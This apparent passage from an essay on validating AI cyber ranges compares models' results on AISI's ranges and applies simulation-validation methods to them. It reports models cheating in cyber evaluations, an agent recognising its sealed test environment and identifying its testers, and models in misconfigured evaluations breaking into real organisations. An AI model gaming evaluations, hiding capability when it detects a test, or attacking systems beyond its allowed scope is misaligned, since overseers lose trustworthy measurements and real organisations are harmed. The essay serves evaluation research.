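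AISI later built harder ranges. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route of attack. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, without internet access and with their safeguards disabled. The table combines AISI's figures for the earlier ranges with the Zero Energy figures in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

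| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
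| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short.

The counts on The Last Ones are small. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 would occur about 37% of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

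GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate on that network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. Further runs on Zero Energy would make this estimate more precise, but they would not show how much the success rate varies between networks.

### Whether the range resembles a real network

Sargent's four activities are a useful guide to the evidence on this question, and they give mixed results.

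Some of the data behind the ranges are limited. The 20 hours for The Last Ones was estimated, not measured. Experts have been timed on just over a third of the tasks in AISI's separate suite of narrower cyber tasks, and the longest tasks have the fewest measured times.

AISI is open about the weaknesses of the conceptual model. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. Zero Energy is closer to a well-run network. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range includes software that automatically protects each machine. It still has no security team to respond to an intrusion, no real users and none of the old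 systems that accumulate in a real company. It also has no cloud services, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today.

Expert involvement is good evidence that the design is sensible. SpecterOps also worked on the earlier ranges, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for its expertise. But SpecterOps sells ranges and advertises their realism, so its own description isn't independent evidence.

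Verification found two differences between the intended network and the one that ran. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they didn't work well with the software that simulated the machines. AISI knew about this difference and could report it. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI will correct the router configuration in future versions.

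Operational validation is the largest gap. AISI's April and May posts do not report any test of whether a range behaves like a real network. Professional testers regularly break into companies' networks with the owners' permission, so AISI could have the same people attempt a range and check whether they take about as long and get stuck in similar places. It could also run a model on both the range and a consenting company's network. AISI has said that it will track how AI-assisted penetration testing performs on real systems, which would provide part of this comparison.

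In one exercise, AISI let several models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own systems, whose defences exactly mirrored those of the production version. Engineers can check each setting in such a copy against the original, but the result applies to one organisation, whereas The Last Ones is meant to represent many.

Comparing results across ranges can also show whether success on one carries over to another. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. It then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so its lead on the easier range did not mean it could break into this hardened network. AISI had said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and Sol's results suggest that this caution was justified.

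### Whether finishing the range measures ability

Even a very close copy of a company's network could produce a misleading score. The harness might lose the model's notes halfway through a run, or someone might have left a password in a file that doesn't exist on the real network. Evidence about whether the score is accurate therefore has to come mainly from the runs.

The evidence that models worked out Zero Energy for themselves, rather than remembering an answer, is fairly strong. The range was new and the models had no internet access, so they had little chance of finding an existing solution. AISI reports that, given only an objective, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, as one would expect from models solving the problem. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

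Because of the router fault, the models' success shows that they could take over the network from a favourable position, but not that they could reach that position from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

Cheating is another reason to read transcripts. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is somewhat harder to identify in a range than in a puzzle, because an attacker is supposed to find routes that the designers overlooked. Exploiting an unplanned weakness in the simulated company is a legitimate success, but exploiting the software that runs the simulation shows a different skill from the one the range is meant to measure. Zero Energy has no planned route, so the evaluators must distinguish these cases without a reference solution.

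On ranges with a planned route, the steps form a chain, which makes partial scores hard to interpret. A model that gets stuck on an early step never reaches the later ones, even if it could do them well. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts in April. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, and few runs tested the later steps.

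In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary office computing. AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Starting some runs partway along the chain would help to measure that ability separately from the ability to attack office systems.

The number of complete attempts has the opposite drawback of exaggerating small differences, because errors compound over many steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model could double its complete attempts from 30% to 60% by raising its success rate per step from about 96.3% to 98.4%. The count is a sensible measure of danger, since an attacker cares about complete attacks, but it is a poor guide to how much the model has improved.

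Failures on the ranges are also minimum estimates of ability, because scores on The Last Ones were still rising at the 100-million-token limit.

Zero Energy had no planted route, so nobody could be certain beforehand that a model could solve it within a reasonable budget. If every model had failed, the range might have been too hard for current models or impossible. The two Astra models showed that it could be solved. Since another model solved it every time, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure reflects a limit of Sol in AISI's setup.

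### How the two kinds of validation differ

Unlike the post office, which can measure its queue, evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't directly observe what they want to estimate. They also can't stage the harmful outcome to check their estimates. Even a real attack would not fully show whether an estimate was right, because a model that failed might have succeeded with a better harness.

This difference is one of degree. Some simulations also lack a full referent, such as those of wars that have never happened or accidents that engineers hope never will. Evaluators can sometimes get a partial referent. The biology trial with novices is a rare planned example, and the misconfigured evaluations of 2026 provided an unplanned one when Anthropic's models broke into real organisations. Those incidents show that such skills can work outside a simulation, but they don't give a success rate,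 because nobody chose the targets to be representative.

Unlike a queue that is being simulated, an AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that can do this could in principle adjust its performance to suit its testers. An unrealistic detail therefore makes the simulation less faithful and may also affect the score, because the model may use it to recognise the test.

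People react to measurement too. A clerk may work faster while being timed, and the modeller would then underestimate the usual wait. The problem is more serious in a capability evaluation because the reaction could hide the capability being tested.

Developers also react, more slowly, by training models to do well on published tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with AI models playing developers, regulators and funders. Keeping test items private brought simulated scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. Dave and colleagues used Sargent's framework to check the simulation, and they treat its results as hypotheses because its structure partly reflects their own choices. A validated cyber-range test may therefore need checking again once developers have had a chance to optimise for it.

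Evaluations also go out of date in a way that simulations usually don't. The post office model becomes invalid if the post office changes, but a cyber range can lose its usefulness even if company networks stay the same, because AI models improve. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, which "was solved the first time we used it", according to AISI remarks quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

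The narrower task suite became too easy earlier. Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the cap that low partly because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

In Sargent's terms, the models under test are part of the conditions for which an evaluation is valid. The Last Ones could rank the models of early 2026, but not two models that finish it every time. A range that every new model solves is still useful for a threshold decision, because it shows that they have all passed that level. It may also separate them by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

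### When a one-sided bound is enough

The post office needs a prediction that is neither much too high nor much too low, but a developer who wants to show that a model is safe may only need one that isn't too low. If a range is easier than any real network, a model that can't finish the range can't break into a real network either, and the developer doesn't have to know how much easier the range is.

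More precisely, the argument requires that a model's chance of success on the real network is no higher than its chance on the range. Any upper limit on its success rate on the range then also applies to the real network. If a model fails all 10 attempts, its true success rate on the range could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, evaluators would need 59 failures and no successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so 59 runs would cost about $10,000, which is affordable.

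Success on an easy range supports a much weaker conclusion. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems it already had access to. This reverses the asymmetry Sargent describes for simulations, where a single failure is decisive, because a single success is enough to demonstrate a capability.

The bound holds only if the range is easier than a real network in every respect that matters. Zero Energy is easier in some ways and harder in others.

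| How Zero Energy differs from many real networks | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| No security team responds to the intrusion | Easier |
| Some built-in Windows protections are off | Easier |
| The models start with more internal access than intended | Easier |
| There are no employees to deceive | Harder |
| There are no old, forgotten systems | Harder |
| There are no cloud services | Could be either |
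| Only one specific goal counts as success | Harder, if an attacker would settle for less |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but it had done better than any other model on The Last Ones. A developer who cited only the Zero Energy failure would have given a false impression of safety, because many companies' networks are probably closer to The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks.

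For the same reason, defenders can learn more from a model's success on Zero Energy than from success on The Last Ones. A company should worry if a model can take over a network with stronger security than its own. Haigh adds that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Both points can be true because the range is configured more securely than many networks but has nobody defending it.

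AISI described its findings on Zero Energy as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the range itself, where a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the models' results. But the models could be less successful against a company with a good security team than they were on the range.

A bound on a model's success rate against one network is also of little use for estimating the risk from an attacker who doesn't care which company falls victim. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into any given company, and a criminal group uses it against 300 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Ten failures on a single range could not come close to ruling out a 1% success rate. The bound is therefore more useful for a threat model in which the attacker wants one particular, well-defended target.

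Making ranges more realistic weakens the one-sided argument. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders, since models may soon solve every range of passive, vulnerable machines. AISI is also working on such ranges, which will better distinguish between strong models and make success stronger evidence of dangerous capability. But a model that fails against a simulated security team might succeed against a company that has none, so evaluators should keep the easy ranges as well.

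### Which simulation methods carry over

A cyber range is both a simulation and an evaluation, and Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, list the evaluation of AI among the ordinary uses of simulation. The distinction still matters because it separates two claims about the range, that it measures ability and that it resembles what it simulates. A written virology test involves only the claim about ability, and the post office simulation involves only the claim about resemblance. A range involves both, and either can turn out to be false.

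Some faults affect both claims. The router setting made Zero Energy differ from its design, and its scores no longer measured the ability to get in from outside. In most cases, though, it helps to know which claim a fault affects, because the repairs differ. For example, adding a security team would make the range more like a real company, but it would not fix a harness that loses the model's notes.

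Several methods for checking simulations are useful for both claims.

| Method | Post office simulation | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Expert walkthrough | The clerk goes through the assumptions with the modeller | Security professionals attempt the range with the model's tools and instructions |
| Extreme cases | With no other customers, nobody waits; with 13 arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing | With the administrator's password supplied, even a weak model should finish; with the target disconnected, none should |
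| Traces | The modeller follows one customer from the door to the counter | The evaluator follows one run from the first command to the result |
| Varied parameters | The modeller changes the arrival rate and sees how the wait changes | The evaluator changes the defences, starting point or budget and sees how the success rate changes |

Having professionals work through The Last Ones would replace the 20-hour estimate with measured times and show whether people get stuck where the models do. The professionals could also point out details that no real company would have. Zero Energy would probably take them far longer, and they might not find a route at all.

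The extreme cases do for a range what a reference solution and an empty submission do for a coding test.

Traces are harder to use on a cyber range than in a queue simulation because a run can last many hours. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators can still only infer an agent's reasons, whereas the modeller of a queue can explain why each customer waited because they wrote the rules.

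Varying the parameters is probably the most valuable of the four for a range, because it addresses the weakness of having only one network. Nobody can test every variation, and Hollmann and colleagues face the same problem with simulations, which usually have infinitely many possible configurations. They divide the configurations into classes and run one from each, assuming the model behaves the same way throughout a class.

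For Zero Energy, evaluators might choose two starting points, three levels of monitoring (none, automatic and human), and networks with and without cloud services, making 12 versions. Ten runs of each, at $168 a run, would cost about $20,000. That is small compared with the cost of five months of development, though versions with human defenders would cost much more because of the staff time. The results would show which features stop a model, which barely slow it down, and whether a bound that holds on one version holds on the others.

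Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of uniform behaviour within a class is unproven even for ordinary simulations. It is riskier here because an attacker looks for the one setting that makes a network different from others of its type. On Zero Energy, a single router setting changed where the attack began, and AISI's designers would presumably have put the network with the faulty router in the same class as the intended network.
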